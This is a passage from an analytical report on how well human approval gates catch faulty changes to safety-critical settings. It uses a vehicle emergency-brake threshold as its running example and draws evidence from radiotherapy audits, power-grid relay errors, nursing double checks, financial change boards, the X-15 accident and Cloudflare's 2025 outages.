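The 29 errors were spread fairly evenly across many causes. Physicists multiplied factors wrongly in a worksheet, copied a number from one beam energy to another, skipped a step of the protocol, or set up the equipment incorrectly. Several errors involved the barometer, which physicists need because air pressure affects the instrument that measures the dose. A faulty barometer can put every beam in the hospital off by the same amount. A colleague who repeats the measurement with that barometer will get the same wrong answer, but an auditor with a separate instrument will not. For the brake, the equivalent of a second barometer is a set of recordings that different analysts have labelled.

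In 12 of the 29 cases, the first audit of the beam did not reveal the error. Four of those errors emerged later as a trend. In the other eight, the beam was calibrated correctly at first and somebody introduced the error afterwards. A careful review at the start could not have caught those eight, so a gate owner who approves a calibration also needs a way to check whether it is still right two years later.

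Performance improved over time in almost every group of audits that Kry and colleagues examined. The longest series comes from the postal programme that the IAEA and the World Health Organization have run since 1969. *50 Years of the IAEA/WHO postal dose audit programme for radiotherapy* (Izewska, Bokulic and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of acceptable results rose from about 50% in the early years to 99%. Hospitals did better in their second and later audits than in their first. They may have learned from the auditors' feedback, and hospitals that return for another audit may be more careful to begin with. Newer machines and better protocols also helped. For machines over 20 years old, fewer than 80% of results were acceptable.

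IROC found errors more often when its staff visited hospitals and measured the beams themselves than when it checked by post. The visits found an error of at least 4% in at least one electron beam at 20% of institutions, and in at least one X-ray beam at 8%. The comparison is loose because the visits go back to 2000 and used a stricter limit, but it suggests that many of the unexplained postal discrepancies were real calibration errors.

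These audits take place after the hospital has put a calibration into use, so they cannot keep a wrong calibration out of service. Because the auditors test beams whether or not anyone suspects a fault, the results give a fair idea of how many calibrations in service are wrong despite the hospital's own checks. The results do not show how many wrong calibrations the hospital's physicists had already caught, which is needed to calculate the catch rate of the internal review.

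### What a physicist's review detects

Plan review is a second check in radiotherapy. Before the patient's first session, a physicist examines the treatment plan, which specifies the dose and the directions of the beams. The review can stop treatment, so it is an approval gate, but each decision affects one patient, and a physicist reviews plans far more often than a gate owner reviews brake updates.

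In *Quality control quantification (QCQ)*, Ford, Terezakis and colleagues (2012) examined which checks could have caught reported errors. Staff at two academic clinics had reported 4,407 incidents from 2007 to 2010, none of which harmed a patient. The researchers assessed whether each of 15 common checks could have detected the 292 incidents with the greatest potential for harm. The physicist's plan review could have detected 63% of them. No other single check reached 50%, but seven checks together could have detected 97%.

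"Could have detected" means that the evidence was available to the reviewer, so a later paper, *Combining automatic plan integrity check (APIC) with standard plan document*, treats about 60% as the ceiling for a physicist who performs perfectly. Actual performance is lower. *The effectiveness of pretreatment physics plan review for detecting errors* (Gopan, Zeng and colleagues, 2016) examined 356 potentially serious near misses at one institution, all of which began before the plan review. The review detected or could have detected 180 of them (51%). Of these, 125 actually went through the review, and the physicists caught 47 (38%).

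That 38%, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, is the closest figure in these records to a gate's catch rate. It covers only errors that the reviewer could have seen. If about half of all errors are visible and physicists notice 38% of those, the review stops about 19% of all errors.

The earlier cost example for the brake assumed a catch rate of 60%, which made a single reviewer worth €62,500 per proposal. At 38% the value falls to €18,500, and at 19% the review costs €19,500 more than it saves. The costs are invented, but the example shows that a catch rate at the level Gopan and colleagues measured can determine whether a slow review is worthwhile.

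The true catch rate may be lower than this figure, because the 125 exclude errors that passed every check and were never found. It may also be higher, because a physicist who spots a mistake and has it corrected in five minutes may not bother to file a report. The study comes from a single institution.

Gopan and colleagues found that 68 of the 180 visible errors fell under three checks: checking the point around which the machine rotates, checking the computed X-ray images that staff use to position the patient, and checking that the plan matched the prescription. Software could potentially have detected 29% of the errors, and 64% of those in a second set of reports from an international database. Because computers do not get tired, the researchers recommended automating checks such as comparing the plan with the prescription, and standardising the rest.

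Combining checks can help even when each one misses many errors. In Ford and colleagues' data, an average of four checks could have detected each serious incident. If each check had caught 38% of the errors visible to it, and their misses had been independent, the four together would have caught 85%. Correlated misses would lower that figure, as they do with two reviewers.

### A check that never fails anything

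Some checks add little even when staff perform them often. *Evaluation of the efficiency and effectiveness of independent dose calculation* reports on a clinic that measured the planned dose on the machine before treatment. In about 4,000 measurements over three years, the staff found no error that required a new plan or a change in the treatment. They had to repeat about 15% of the measurements, often because of mistakes in the measuring.

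The clinic's staff found data-entry and other human errors through ordinary chart checks. The measurements were insensitive to these errors, so four thousand clean results did not mean that the clinic had made no mistakes. Ford and colleagues likewise concluded that this kind of measurement added little to other checks.

A track test can have the same weakness. If every proposed threshold passes, the learning engineers may be very good, or the test may be unable to detect the kind of bad threshold they propose. The test engineers can check by running the test with a threshold they know is too high, such as 0.95. If that passes too, the test does not reliably catch thresholds that make the brake fire too late.

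Automation may make the physicist's task harder. In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) planted wrong values in automatically generated plans. Two of the five physicists never checked the safety margins. The other three found every wrong margin but also flagged many correct ones.

### Wrong settings on the power grid

A protective relay is more like an emergency brake than a radiotherapy machine is. It monitors the current and voltage on a power line and opens a circuit breaker when it detects a fault, such as a tree touching the line. It has to act within a fraction of a second, and its settings determine when it acts. Engineers normally calculate these settings from a model of the grid rather than learning them from data. Opening the breaker needlessly may cut off healthy equipment, and failing to open it during a fault leaves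 a dangerous current flowing.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) collects reports of misoperations, in which a protection system acted when it should not have, acted too slowly, or failed to act. Misoperations played a part in 34 of the 60 transmission-related events that NERC reported for 2024, according to RTO Insider's *IESO Reliability Compliance Plan Focuses on CIP, Modeling, IBRs* (2026).

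The *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025) from WECC, the reliability organisation for western North America, lists 214 misoperations, 4.55% of all protection operations. Wrong settings caused 88 of them (41%), more than any other cause. They had caused 62 in 2020, 76 in 2021, 73 in 2022 and 55 in 2023. WECC suggests that unfamiliar new relays and the loss of experienced staff may have contributed to the increase.

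Wrong settings caused a smaller share of misoperations in other data. *NERC MISOPS*, an earlier study of NERC's reports, put the share at about a quarter. ReliabilityFirst's *2024 Misoperation Performance and Improvement Opportunities* covers another region, where wrong settings caused 23 of 133 misoperations (17%). These shares can mislead because they also depend on how often misoperations have other causes. Wrong settings caused misoperations in about 1.9% of all operations in the West and 1.2% in the ReliabilityFirst region.

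WECC counted 104 misoperations in a category that combines wrong settings with mistakes in logic and design. The relay tripped needlessly in 95 of them and acted too slowly or not at all in the other nine. WECC attributes this imbalance to a general preference for relays that trip too readily over relays that may not trip. Manufacturers usually tune emergency brakes the other way, to avoid needless braking, so a mistaken brake setting is more likely to show up as a failure to brake before a collision.

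The rarer error can be more serious. The western misoperation that scored highest on NERC's impact scale between 2020 and 2024 occurred when a relay with a wrong setting responded too slowly to a fault at a large transformer. If the brake's gate owner judged field performance by the number of incidents, they could overlook a few dangerous misses among many harmless stops.

### Escapes without a count of catches

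The relay records are weak evidence of how well people review settings, because they contain only the errors that got through. If every wrong setting in use soon caused one misoperation, the 88 western cases would fit a review that caught 90% of 880 wrong settings, or one that caught half of 176. In practice, a wrong setting may also do nothing for years, until a fault occurs where the setting matters. Some of the 88 cases may therefore involve settings approved long before 2024, and the increase since 2023 doesn't show that reviewers had become less careful.

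WECC recommends stronger peer review, standard templates for settings, and tests that connect the actual relay to a simulated grid, but gives no figures for what peer review catches. White papers from MRO, the reliability organisation for the middle of North America, also recommend better design review and testing. They warn that compressed construction schedules can contribute to misoperations when nobody has thoroughly validated the protection. A NERC working group (2026) planned a report on wrong settings and relay failures and expected a first draft in August. The report could be more informative if it recorded, for each wrong setting, whether anyone had reviewed it and what the reviewer had examined.

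Reviewing settings on paper also can't catch mistakes made later on the equipment. WECC separately counted 17 cases in 2024 in which field staff left something wrong after their work, mostly in the wiring. In an average year, about two such cases involve the wrong settings on a relay. For example, a technician might load temporary values for a test and forget to restore the approved ones. WECC advises the engineers who issue the settings to compare them with those left on the relay. A car maker can automate this check by having each car report the code of the calibration file it is using and comparing it with the approved file's code.

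### Double checks on the ward

In the simulations, pairs of nurses who checked independently caught more drug errors than nurses working alone. Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, looked at whether nurses check independently during ordinary work. Observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients, and recorded how the nurses checked each dose. A reviewer who did not know the type of check compared the doses with the patients' records to find errors.

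Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. The nurses checked independently in 36 cases (1.0%). In 3,296 cases (92.5%) the check was "primed", meaning one nurse shared information that could influence the other, for instance by reading out the dose she had calculated. In the remaining 231 cases the check was incomplete or did not happen.

Where the policy applied, the researchers found no significant association between double checking and errors. The odds ratio was 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21), so the data are consistent with anything from a 35% reduction in the odds of an error to a 21% increase. The estimate is imprecise partly because few doses went without a full double check. Only 36 checks were independent, too few to show how well independent checks worked. The study provides good evidence that required checks are seldom independent, but its evidence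 that primed checks are useless is weaker.

The policy let nurses decide whether to double-check another 1,577 doses, and they double-checked 416. Errors were less common among the double-checked doses, with an odds ratio of 0.71 and an interval from 0.54 to 0.95. A nurse who asks for help because something looks odd probably pays more attention to the answer than one who follows a routine. But more careful nurses may also be more likely to ask, in which case the check itself explains less of the difference.

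Each double check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours of work for every 1,000 doses. The hospital spent that time whether or not the second nurse checked independently. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a systematic review, warns that a documented check is not necessarily an independent one. The barriers it lists include interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse, and a belief that the check is unnecessary.

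At the brake manufacturer, a primed check might be a meeting in which the learning engineers present their case for 0.80 and the approver signs at the end. The release tool would record the same signature if the approver had spent a week on a separate analysis. If the approver is supposed to enter a provisional verdict before the meeting but usually leaves it blank, the approver is mostly listening to the engineers rather than providing the second check the company pays for.

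### One million changes at financial firms

The largest record of approval decisions comes from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms. It collected data from 23 banks, insurers and other firms on more than a million technology changes they made in 2019. Most of the changes were to ordinary business software, where a failure may lock customers out of their accounts but is unlikely to injure them.

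According to the FCA, 1.6% of all changes led to an incident. For major changes, which firms consider high in risk or impact, the figure was 3.8%, or about 2,600 incidents after nearly 68,000 changes. Firms usually send major changes to a change advisory board, a committee of staff that assesses, authorises and schedules them. These boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none all year. The FCA questioned how effective the boards were as a safeguard, and suggested that many of them do more to keep changes from conflicting with each other than to inspect them.

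Neither percentage measures the share of faulty changes that the boards caught. Major changes are more complex than others, and firms told the FCA that they often cannot break major changes into smaller parts. Suppose 8% of proposed major changes would have caused an incident without review, and the boards reduced this to 3.8%. The boards would have prevented more than half of the incidents, but major changes would still have failed more than twice as often as the average change.

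The approval rate doesn't show how many bad changes the boards caught either, since a reviewer in the earlier model approved 92% of updates while stopping most of the unsafe ones. The FCA's figures allow a rough calculation of the possible range. If the boards reviewed all the major changes and approved exactly 90%, they approved 68,000 proposals and rejected about 7,600. If every rejected proposal would have caused an incident, the boards caught 7,600 of about 10,200 bad changes, or 74%. The catch rate falls to 0 if none would have, so the published data fit any rate from 0 to 74%.

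A proposer may also withdraw or repair a weak change before the meeting, a benefit that the rejections would not show. The FCA could have narrowed the range by collecting the reasons for each rejection and the number of proposals withdrawn or revised.

Firms made more than 33,000 emergency changes, which had a quicker review, and 1.5% of them led to a new incident, a slightly lower rate than for other changes. This does not show that the normal review is unnecessary. The FCA notes that an incident was often already open for the problem under repair, so staff may not have recorded a new one, and that people may take more care in an emergency. Emergency changes made up 3% to 5% of all changes overall, but almost 20% at some firms.

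### Older governance and fewer incidents

Firms whose arrangements for governing technology changes were more than a year old had proportionally fewer incidents than firms with newer ones. Most firms' arrangements were six months to a year old. The result gives some support for stable procedures, because reviewers who work together longer learn which changes tend to go wrong.

Incidents may also have led to the new governance arrangements, rather than the reverse, because a firm is likely to reorganise its governance after a bad year. Firms with old, poorly understood computer systems also had more failed changes, and with 23 firms it is hard to separate these influences. The finding covers governance as a whole, from senior management down, and not the approval boards specifically.

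The incident counts need some caution. The FCA gives a total of 13,767 in its main text and nearly 20,000 in its annex. Firms supplied the numbers and decided which incidents to attribute to a change and which changes to call major. A firm that investigates thoroughly may therefore look worse than one that seldom traces an incident to its cause.

### What DORA found about outside approval

For its 2019 *State of DevOps Report*, DORA surveyed software teams and compared how organisations approve changes with how well they deliver software. Its measures include lead time, which is how long a change takes to reach users, and the change fail rate, which is the share of changes that go wrong in service. Approval by a board or senior manager outside the team was associated with worse delivery performance. DORA found no evidence that more formal, external review was associated with a lower change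 fail rate.

DORA attributes this to the size of releases. When approval is slow, teams save up their changes and release many at once. A large release has more that can go wrong, and its approvers may be too far from the work to understand the implications. DORA reports that its data supported this explanation. The FCA also found that firms making smaller, more frequent releases had fewer problems with them.

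Part of that pattern is arithmetic. Suppose each change has a 1% chance of being faulty. A release with one change fails 1% of the time and a release with ten fails 9.6% of the time, although the share of changes that are faulty is the same. A higher failure rate per release therefore does not by itself mean that users suffer more faults. But large releases make faults harder to trace. If the manufacturer changes the braking threshold together with the pedestrian-prediction software, and needless stops double, the field-safety analysts must first work out which change caused the increase.

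DORA's alternative keeps separation of duties, but the reviewer is a colleague of the author who checks each change while the work is going on. The team's software records the comments and approval. Automated tests run on every change, and monitoring detects faults soon after release. The board coordinates teams, improves the process, and makes decisions such as whether to accept more risk for an earlier launch, but it no longer approves individual changes. DORA also found that teams performed better when their members clearly understood the approval process, so just explaining the existing rules can help a company.

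Applying these findings to a brake is risky. The respondents reported on their own organisations, and the same person may have described both the approval process and the failures. The survey shows associations, and companies with riskier systems are more likely to require outside approval. If those companies would otherwise have had twice as many failures as the rest, a review that halved their failures would only bring them level, and the survey would show no association. The survey's failure to find a benefit also does not show that there is none.

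Users of ordinary software notice most failures within hours, and a team can usually restore the old version before anybody is hurt. DORA's approach relies on both advantages, which a brake lacks. Monitoring can also catch needless braking, but missed collisions are too rare in the first weeks of a phased release for monitoring to reveal a problem. A reviewer from the same team might meet the rule that nobody approves their own change, but ISO 26262 requires more independence for the safety assessment of the most critical functions.

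The manufacturer can still adopt much of DORA's advice. A fellow engineer can review the labels and code while the work is in progress, and automated tests can reject a threshold that fails a known scenario before it reaches the gate owner. The outside approver would then see fewer proposals, each with a single change, and could spend the time saved on questions the team is badly placed to judge, such as whether its recordings represent winter traffic.

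### Estimating a catch rate from ordinary work

A gate owner can estimate the catch rate without planting faulty proposals by having two reviewers work separately and comparing their findings. Suppose that over several years the evidence packages contain 100 faults, and each reviewer finds 60. If their findings are independent, 36 faults will be on both lists. The second reviewer has found 36 of the first reviewer's 60, or 60%, so the gate owner can infer that the second reviewer finds about 60% of all faults. Dividing the second reviewer's 60 finds by 0.6 gives the correct total of 100, without anyone needing a full list of the faults.

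The method overestimates the catch rate when reviewers tend to miss the same faults. With a correlation of 0.5 between reviewers, 48 faults appear on both lists. The gate owner would infer a catch rate of 80% and a total of 75 faults, when there are actually 100. The estimated catch rate is therefore best treated as an upper limit.

The gate owner could also copy the radiotherapy auditors and retest approved updates that nobody suspects. For the brake, an outside laboratory might relabel the recordings with its own analysts and repeat the track tests with its own dummies. But a single manufacturer has few updates to test. In the earlier model, a reviewer approves about 92 of 100 updates, and 2 of those 92 are unsafe. If the laboratory picks ten of the 92 at random, it will miss both unsafe ones 79% of the time. The radiotherapy auditors could find errors in fewer than 1% of beams because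 they had results from many hospitals. Brake manufacturers would likewise have to pool their audits to learn much from them.

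## Case reports of changes that passed or were stopped

Audits and incident counts show that wrong settings reach service, but they seldom show how each one got past the people who might have stopped it. Accident investigations and companies' own accounts sometimes do. Two failures are documented almost minute by minute: the 1967 crash of a rocket plane whose controller adjusted its own gains, and a 2025 outage that began when a program sent a faulty file to every machine in a company's network. In both cases, new values took effect without a person approving each one. Changes that somebody stopped are much less well documented.

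### A controller that set its own gain

The X-15 was a single-seat research aircraft that a B-52 bomber released at about 45,000 feet. Its pilot steered with the tail surfaces in the atmosphere and with small rockets where the air was too thin for them. Moving the tail had almost no effect near the top of a high flight, but the same movement could turn the aircraft sharply a minute or two later in denser air. The right gain therefore changed greatly during a single flight.

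On two of the three X-15s, the pilot selected the gains. For the third, the US Air Force ordered an adaptive control system in 1959, partly to find out whether such a system would work both in and out of the atmosphere. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes a system that compared the aircraft's rate of rotation with the rate the pilot had commanded, then multiplied the difference by the gain to set how far the tail moved. It set the gain without measuring the air, by raising it until the controls began to oscillate slightly and then adjusting it to keep the oscillation small. Oscillation starts at what is called the critical gain, so the system always operated close to the limit of stability.

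The system adapted from moment to moment, without a stored data set. For an approval gate, though, it resembles online learning, because people had approved the rule for adjusting the gain and the gain's upper and lower limits, and the system chose each value within those limits.

When the aircraft re-entered the atmosphere, the adaptive system damped its swaying earlier than the fixed-gain system on the other two aircraft did, and NASA considered it superior for flights that left the atmosphere. It also compensated for changes to the aircraft, such as a half-inch experimental coating on one side of the tail. But this compensation removed some familiar cues that pilots missed, and they generally didn't notice when an electronic component failed in flight. A self-adjusting brake could similarly hide a deteriorating sensor from the analysts who monitor it, unless the brake reported how far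 it had moved its own threshold.

### What the tests found and what they left

Engineers connected the adaptive system to a full-size working copy of the X-15's controls, with a computer simulating the flight. They found faults that had not appeared in trials on another aircraft. Slack in the X-15's mechanical linkages let the gain drift above its critical value, and the pilot's stick shook. A sharp movement of the stick could push the gain so low that the small rockets briefly switched off. The engineers corrected both faults before the first flight. They also lowered the whole permitted range of gains after a flight with the older system showed that the tail could resonate.

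NASA's engineers also recognised early in development that the tail surfaces could not follow large commands, particularly at high gain. The surfaces moved at no more than 26 degrees per second, and at high gain the system could command faster movement than that. The same two surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so a large pitch command could leave nothing for roll. This weakness could not be entirely removed.

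The acceptance test consisted of seven flights. The engineers dealt with every known or suspected deficiency before the fifth flight, then used the last three to demonstrate that the system met its specification. Three successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%, by the calculation used earlier for the brake's clean record. These three flights could show that the system worked, but not that it would keep working in rare conditions.

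Nine pilots then made 58 more flights with it. The system often failed to hold the gain near its critical value. As the aircraft descended into denser air, the gain should have fallen, but slack in the controls could leave it at its maximum. On two flights the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. One of these incidents began with a modest pitch command while the pitch gain was at its maximum, far above the critical value. Large signals overloaded the electronics and masked the oscillation that the gain changer was meant to detect, so the gain changer raised the gain when it should have lowered it.

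The gain was inside its approved range throughout. If the tail becomes ten times as effective during a descent, the critical gain falls to roughly a tenth, and a gain that was suitable at the top is about ten times too high. A fixed upper limit can prevent this only if it is low enough for the densest air, which would remove the benefit of adapting. Lowering the limit as the air grew denser would have required the air measurements the designers wanted to avoid. The narrow band suggested for the brake, 0.68 to 0.72, has the same weakness if 0.72 is safe on dry roads but not on snow.

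The record of those two flights contained enough information for a reviewer to reopen the original approval. But the programme did not redesign the gain changer after the incidents. Its only functional change to the adaptive system was to remove two other functions before the system's tenth flight. A release condition for a self-adjusting controller should therefore specify which events cancel the approval. For the brake, one such event might be any movement of the threshold in the wrong direction.

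### The last flight

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams flew the adaptive X-15 on its 65th flight. A pod on the right wingtip carried a moving probe for an experiment, which nobody had operated before on a high-altitude flight. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, reconstructs what followed.

One minute after release, at about 90,000 feet, the probe's motor began to arc, which disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for the next two and three quarter minutes. The aircraft's transmitted data became erratic at once, and a controller noticed that the transmitted altitude and speed disagreed with the radar. Adams reported warning lights for his flight computer and instruments. Another member of the ground team saw unusually large control movements and told the flight controller that the pilot was having a control problem. Adams then reported that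 he had lost his pitch and roll dampers, which steady the aircraft, and fifteen seconds later the flight controller told him that he was "looking real good".

The aircraft was slowly turning away from its direction of flight. Adams had switched his main attitude instrument to a mode that pilots used only occasionally, and he seems to have later read it as if it were in its normal mode. Nearly three minutes after the arcing began, he radioed that he was in a spin. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* places the loss of control at 230,000 feet and near Mach 5. According to NASA's *X-15 Ship #3 Launched over Delamar Lake, NV*, some combination of piloting and the aircraft's own stability ended the spin, leaving the aircraft upside down in a steep dive.

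Seven seconds after the spin ended, the adaptive system began driving the tail surfaces back and forth between their limits of travel at their maximum rate. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds later, and Adams was killed.

Nobody could have approved or refused a gain setting in those 17 seconds, but people had earlier chances to stop the accident. Management could have required the probe to pass tests in flight-like conditions, but it did not require such tests for experimental equipment that it considered not "flight critical". Ground control could have ended the mission when the warnings arrived, and Barshi and colleagues judge that the flight would then very likely have been recoverable. Adams could have switched off the adaptive system, which would probably have prevented the final oscillation. The procedure called for this when he took manual control of the small rockets, but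 the evidence indicates that he forgot under an extremely high workload.

### Competing explanations

Investigators have disagreed about the cause, and each explanation suggests a different precaution. According to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*, the original accident board found that technical problems had added to the pilot's workload and that vertigo had contributed to the accident. The board recommended medical screening of future X-15 pilots and a heading display in the control room.

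Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky focused on the controller in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008). They simulated the aircraft and its adaptive system, and represented the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one of the two tail surfaces. The simulated aircraft drifted off its heading, spun and dived. With a modern adaptive controller they designed, it recovered from the same fault. They concluded that all of the programme's roughly 200 flights would have been safe with such a controller.

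That conclusion is too strong. They chose the 80% loss as something the electrical disturbance could have caused, and they worked without recorded data from the accident flight. Their simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing rocking before the spin or the recovery from it. They also designed both the new controller and the test it passed, which a gate owner would not accept from the learning engineers.

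*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014), a later NASA review, described the crash as the first and only fatal accident in a crewed aerospace vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. Barshi, Statler and Orr, who all worked on that review, wrote in their own account that the untested probe started the sequence by causing an electrical fault, and that the controller's oscillation produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft. They found no evidence that disorientation had impaired Adams during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres.

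Their explanation fits the timing best, since the electrical disturbance came first and the ground team could see its effects. It also makes the accident poor evidence against adaptive control in general. Without the probe, the aircraft might have landed safely that day with the same controller, and a fixed-gain aircraft might also have been lost with failing electronics and a pilot who could not rely on his instruments. But the adaptive system had a known way of failing, and the emergency put the aircraft in a state where that failure was likely.

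Ground control's decision looks easier in hindsight than it was. The flight controller had to judge the warnings as they arrived, without knowing that a crash would follow, and with a full programme of experiments to complete. Judging the decision fairly would require knowing how often flights with similar warnings had landed safely.

### A faulty file every few minutes

Cloudflare carries and protects the traffic of a large number of websites. One of its services uses a machine-learning model to score each request for a web page, so that the website's owner can block automated programs, or bots. The case is relevant because software generated the model's configuration and deployed it without any approval. However, the service is not a safety-critical controller, and the failure mainly stopped people from reaching websites.

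The model reads a file listing its features, the traits of a request that it uses to make a prediction. A program rebuilt this file every five minutes and sent it to the whole network, because bot operators change their tactics quickly. Spending ten minutes reviewing each of the 288 files produced a day would take 48 hours of work, so human approval of every file was impractical.

According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers changed the permissions on a database at 11:05 on 18 November 2025 to improve security. The change had nothing directly to do with bots, but it let the program that built the feature file see a second copy of each table. The program's query did not specify which copy to use, so the file filled with duplicate entries.

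The software that reads the file had a limit of 200 features, well above the 60 or so in normal use. Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, but the number of features must have more than tripled to exceed the limit. The newer version of the software crashed when it loaded the oversized file, and visitors saw error pages. In effect, the limit was an acceptance criterion, but Cloudflare applied it on live machines after release. If the program that built the file had checked the limit and kept the previous file when the new one exceeded it, the outage would not have happened in this form.

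The older version of the software kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so websites that blocked likely bots also turned away many real visitors. This failure more closely resembles that of a badly calibrated brake, which would also keep running and make wrong decisions without an error message.

### Why the return to the old file took three hours

An automatic test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors in Cloudflare's timeline. Staff did not stop new files from going out until 14:24, and most traffic had recovered by 14:30.

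The database change was being introduced gradually, which made the fault harder to find. The query produced a bad file only when it ran on a part of the database that already had the new permissions. Every file, good or bad, went to the whole network, so the service repeatedly failed and recovered. This looked like an attack, especially because Cloudflare's public status page, hosted elsewhere, happened to go down at the same time.

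A phased release limits harm only if its effects are confined to the first phase. If the brake manufacturer sent new labelling software to one analyst in ten, but a threshold fitted to all the analysts' labels went to every car, a fault in the software could still affect every car.

A later post, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), reports that the company's own security systems also slowed the response by keeping staff from the tools they needed. Some internal systems depended on others that had failed. Customers without an open session could not log in to change their settings, because the login page used a Cloudflare service that was down. A brake manufacturer has the same problem if the analyst who can order a rollback must first log in through the system the update broke.

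### Gates for software but not for settings

Cloudflare already released software in stages. Each new version went first to the traffic of its own employees and then to growing shares of customers, starting with those on free plans, and the system could automatically reverse a release if it detected a fault. Configuration changes skipped these stages and reached the network within seconds. The company now accepts that configuration changes need the same care, and that near-instant changes are often useful but rarely necessary.

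The distinction led to a second outage on 5 December. Staff were hurrying to protect customers from a weakness in React, a widely used programming framework, and changed a tool that the company's security analysts used. The change again went everywhere at once, and 28% of the applications behind the network failed for about 25 minutes. People made this change deliberately, and it was not a learned update, but it reached the network by the same route as the change behind the November failure.

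By May 2026, Cloudflare had built a system that releases configuration changes in stages, monitors the results and reverses a change that causes errors. If a machine cannot read a new file, it now keeps the last file that worked. If no old file is available, it lets the traffic through without the bot check. The company had also given staff backup access to 18 important services, and more than 200 people practised using it in April.

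Cloudflare claims that if the November change happened again, its staged release system would detect it after it had affected only a small percentage of traffic. This prediction is believable because the fault produced errors within minutes on the machines that received it, and a staged release doesn't depend on anyone having foreseen the mistake. The company also says that its new coding rules would have blocked both faults before release, but that claim deserves more caution because it wrote the rules after learning what the faults were.

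These defences would be less effective for the brake. A file that changes 0.70 to 0.80 has the right size and format, and every car could read it. An automatic limit could reject 8.0 typed in place of 0.80, but neither that limit nor a few weeks of staged release could show that the brake misses no more pedestrians at 0.80 than at 0.70.

### Changes that nobody connected to the controller

The X-15 failure began with a probe experiment in a wingtip pod, and the Cloudflare failure began with a change to database permissions. Neither was a change to the component that a reviewer would have been watching, the adaptive controller or the bot detector, so someone who reviewed only changes to that component would have received no proposal.

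FAA's *Response to Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020) summarises an outside committee's review of how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft. For changes to an existing design, the committee recommended evaluating effects across equipment, people and the environment. It wanted guidance to highlight the vulnerabilities that can arise when a manufacturer adapts existing systems several times. It also asked the FAA to clarify who assesses the assumptions behind the decision about whether a change is significant. On the X-15, that decision was to label the probe "not flight critical", which excluded it from testing.

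The brake manufacturer could require every team that supplies power, data or software to the brake to notify the gate owner of its changes. Most changes would need only a quick look. The gate owner would have to avoid reviewing them all fully, because a full review of every change to the headlights would leave less time to review the threshold.

The committee also examined delegation, under which the FAA authorises a manufacturer's own staff to do certification work for the agency. It considered delegation effective as long as controls protect those employees from undue pressure from the company's business interests. The FAA promised to help delegated staff recognise and respond to such pressure, and to deal with actual cases. These plans and expert judgements do not show how often pressure leads somebody to approve an unsafe design.

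Neither Barshi and colleagues nor Cloudflare describes an approver who gave in to commercial pressure. Cloudflare's omission is weak evidence that this didn't happen, since a company has little reason to disclose it. But the mechanisms in both accounts would have caused the failures even if everyone involved had been free to object.

### Who could have stopped each change

Setting the cases side by side makes the missing step in each easier to see.

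| Change | Was it learned? | Who or what proposed it | Who could stop it | What they knew | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-15 gain during descent | Adapted in flight | The control system | The pilot, by switching the system off | The system could oscillate near its maximum gain | Aircraft destroyed, pilot killed |
| X-15 wingtip probe | No | The research programme | Management before flight, ground control during it | No tests in flight-like conditions, then several warnings | Electrical fault that began the accident |
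| Cloudflare's feature file | Input to a learned model, but the fault was in a database query | An automatic program | Nobody before release | Nobody reviewed the file | About three hours of widespread errors |
| Cloudflare's December change | No | Staff responding to a security threat | No staged gate before release | The threat was urgent | 28% of applications down for about 25 minutes |
| Waymo's blocked deployment | Not published | Not published | Waymo's reviewers | A single event, not described | Deployment blocked |

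The probe is the change that a more independent approver would have been most likely to stop. Somebody outside the research programme, with the power to ground the aircraft, could have asked why new electrical equipment was exempt from testing. But the exemption mattered more than who the approver reported to, because an independent reviewer who accepted it would still have let the probe fly. An independent reviewer might also have reopened the approval of the gain changer after the two earlier losses of roll control.

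The ground team used its information badly during the flight. Different people had noticed the radar discrepancy, the large control movements and the pilot's warnings, but the flight controller kept reassuring the pilot. The team needed a rule set beforehand, such as ending the mission after two independent signs of malfunction. Such a rule would sometimes end a flight that would have gone well, but on a research flight the main loss would be an experiment, so a low threshold for stopping would have been reasonable.

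When the flight computer malfunctioned, the pilot had no backup source of readings that was reliable at high altitude, and the reading on his main instrument could mean two different things. An approver in the manufacturer's office has a similar problem when a column of a test report sometimes gives the estimated collision probability and sometimes the measured one.

An independent approver would not have helped with Cloudflare's feature file, because no person could have reviewed 288 files a day. Automatic limits and a staged release were the right tools. A second engineer might have spotted the fault in the December change, but the first was already in a hurry, and people miss a great deal when they check under time pressure. Sending the change to a small share of traffic first would have limited the damage even if nobody understood the mistake.

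None of these failures involved a setting that an algorithm had estimated badly from data. The X-15's controller came closest, because it misread its own signals and set its gain too high. The cases therefore provide little evidence about whether a human reviewer can recognise a bad learned threshold, and more about the exemptions, the release route, and the means of returning to the old version.

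### Refusals leave few traces

The published cases are mostly failures, however well approval gates work. This is because crashes are investigated, but a company has no obligation to tell anyone when a reviewer refuses an update.

In the earlier model, the reviewer stopped 3 of 5 unsafe updates and let 2 through. Suppose that half of the unsafe updates that get through lead to a public report, and that companies publish one refusal in fifty. The public would then see an average of 0.06 refusals for every failure. A reader who took the published cases as a fair sample would conclude that the reviewer catches about 6% of unsafe updates, instead of 60%.

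Favarò and colleagues mention in a footnote that single events have blocked or restricted deployments at Waymo, but they do not describe these events or say who raised them, what the reviewers knew or what the company changed afterwards. The footnote is still useful because in it Waymo's own staff state that the company's process can stop a release. It does not include how many deployments went ahead that should also have been blocked. OpenAI has disclosed slightly more by naming GPT-6.1 Astra as a model that it held back.

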